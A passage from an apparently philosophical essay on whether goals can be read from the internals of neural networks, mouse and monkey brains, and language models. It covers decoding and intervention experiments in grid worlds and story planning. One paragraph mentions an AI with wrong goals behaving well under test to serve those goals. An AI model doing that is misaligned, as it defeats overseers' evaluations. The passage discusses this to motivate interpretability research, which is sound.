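Rajcic and Søgaard tried to show that this kind of search is hopeless. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They then gave each network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to another classifier and tested whether it could identify the task the network had learned. It did no better than chance, and neither did a more flexible classifier. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights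 can serve the same goal.

The networks had no environment to act on, so "goal" here only means the task they were trained for. Despite this result, if networks trained on the two tasks sort some points differently, their weights must contain information about the task, because weights determine everything a network outputs. The classifiers couldn't find that information, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifiers might be the reason.

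A goal is especially hard to find in raw weights. If a network has ten units in a middle layer, we can rearrange them in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output, and each arrangement gives a different list of weights. Most research instead studies the activity of a single network while it works on a task. The experiment is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network, but it doesn't rule out finding one in a particular network.

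### Neurons that track progress

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) carried out a more informative search in the brains of mice. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, they trained 13 mice to collect water at four places in a nine-square maze, always in the same order. After the fourth drink, water was available at the first place again. Each new task used different places but kept the four-step loop.

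With experience, the mice learned that the places formed a loop. On the first trial of a new task, they often went straight from the fourth place to the first, though they had never made that journey in that task. They did this more often than chance would predict, and more often than they returned to the first place too early.

The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in seven of the mice. Of these neurons, 74% responded to how far the mouse had got toward its next drink. A neuron that fires at the halfway point, for example, fires after two steps of a four-step journey and after three steps of a six-step one. These responses carried over from task to task, wherever the water was. Speed, elapsed time and distance didn't explain them.

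Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that mice needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it, since they can represent their progress instead. That is right about an individual progress neuron, whose activity doesn't reveal which square the mouse is heading for. But El-Gaby and colleagues also found that some progress neurons became active at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step, such as a visit to a certain place. Together, these neurons carried information about the whole sequence of future steps. The mice therefore had internal states that specified where they would go next, though these states were spread over many neurons and rearranged for each task.

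Other experiments have found states that look more like a separate goal. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* describes recordings from monkeys that saw a signal for an abstract goal and only later selected an action to meet it. Some neurons represented the goal before the monkey could specify the action. *Predictive goal coding by dentate gyrus somatostatin-expressing interneurons in male mice* (Yuan, Cazala and colleagues, 2025) reports cells that were active before mice reached the reward locations they had been trained to find in a virtual environment. Brains may well use several arrangements, so a structural view that required a single stored target would be too narrow.

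### Reading a state and changing it

These are all recordings, and an internal state can carry information about a goal without helping to select actions. The needle on a car's fuel gauge shows how much fuel is left, but moving the needle won't make the car go further. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point about language models and recommends that researchers first read a variable from the model's activity, then change that activity and see whether the model's choices change. Turning a thermostat's dial is a simple test of this kind.

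In grid-world experiments, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a language model's map of the grid from its internal activity just before its written reasoning. The map had about 70% of the squares right, and even on the largest grids the best guess for the goal's position was, on average, less than two squares out. After the reasoning, the map was harder to decode, but the model's next move was easier to predict. A small network trained to predict that move from the activity was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing.

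The network also decoded some of the model's longer plans. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all five of the next moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, while random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. This comparison flatters the network, because routes often repeat a move, and guessing "move right" five times would probably beat random guessing too.

The share of the model's mistakes that would have been correct on the reconstructed map ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% on the most maze-like ones. Chance matches are more likely on open grids, which could explain part of the difference.

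Arghal and colleagues had much less success when they replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different square. Replacing a single layer's activity at the points where they had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activity at once changed the model's moves, but only when they did so at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing all the activity at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about where the model stores its goal. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

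Studies of planning in text face the same difficulty. If researchers can read a later event in a story from a model's current activity, the model may be planning that event, or the information may just help predict the next word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests reading future events and steering the story separately. It also cites a stricter standard from Hanna and Ameisen, that changing the internal state should affect both the later target and the text that prepares for it. For example, if a model plans to end a line of verse with "light", changing the planned word to "sea" should also change the words that lead up to it. The results of such experiments on rhymes have varied with the model and with where researchers intervene.

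*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about them. On the evidence so far, researchers can often read goal-relevant information from a system, but find it much harder to show that this information controls what the system does.

### What looking inside can settle

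Internal evidence is most useful for predicting behaviour that nobody has tested. If we looked inside the smell-following mouse and the planner and found that only one built a map and searched it for routes, we could predict which would get round a wire fence. If we found a state in the CoinRun agent that responded to the wall and guided its movements, but no comparable state for the coin, we would have good reason to expect it to ignore a coin in the middle of the level.

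This matters most when a test might influence the result. Arghal and colleagues mention that an AI system with the wrong goals could behave well because good behaviour served those goals for the time being. Its test results would look the same as those of a system with the right goals. If its goals were readable, looking inside could reveal the difference before circumstances changed. If Davidson was right that the goal someone acts on is a cause of the action, internal evidence could also help show which of two goals the person acted on.

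None of this refutes the behavioural view, because its defenders can say that the planner's map matters for showing what the planner would do at a fence, which was always part of its policy. Internal evidence is also only as good as our understanding of the mechanism. A network trained to read maps from a model's activity on small grids may misread the activity on larger ones, and we would need to observe the model on those larger grids to find out.

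The structural view also faces an objection that better instruments wouldn't remove. A complete description of what is inside a system might leave out what the system is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also mention an astronaut who sets off for the Evening Star and learns from an astronomer that she is on her way to Venus. In a simpler example, two identical thermostats in different houses have the same internal states, but one keeps a kitchen at 20 degrees and the other a bedroom.

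Suppose we put a yellow sponge in the mouse's maze. By studying the mouse's brain, we might correctly predict that it will run to the sponge, but we would still have to decide whether it had found what it was looking for or had made a mistake. If yellow things in its past were nearly always cheese, and it spits out the sponge and goes on searching, "mistake" is the better description. Part of the evidence comes from the mouse's history and from what the sponge is made of, and we could learn neither from the mouse's brain alone.
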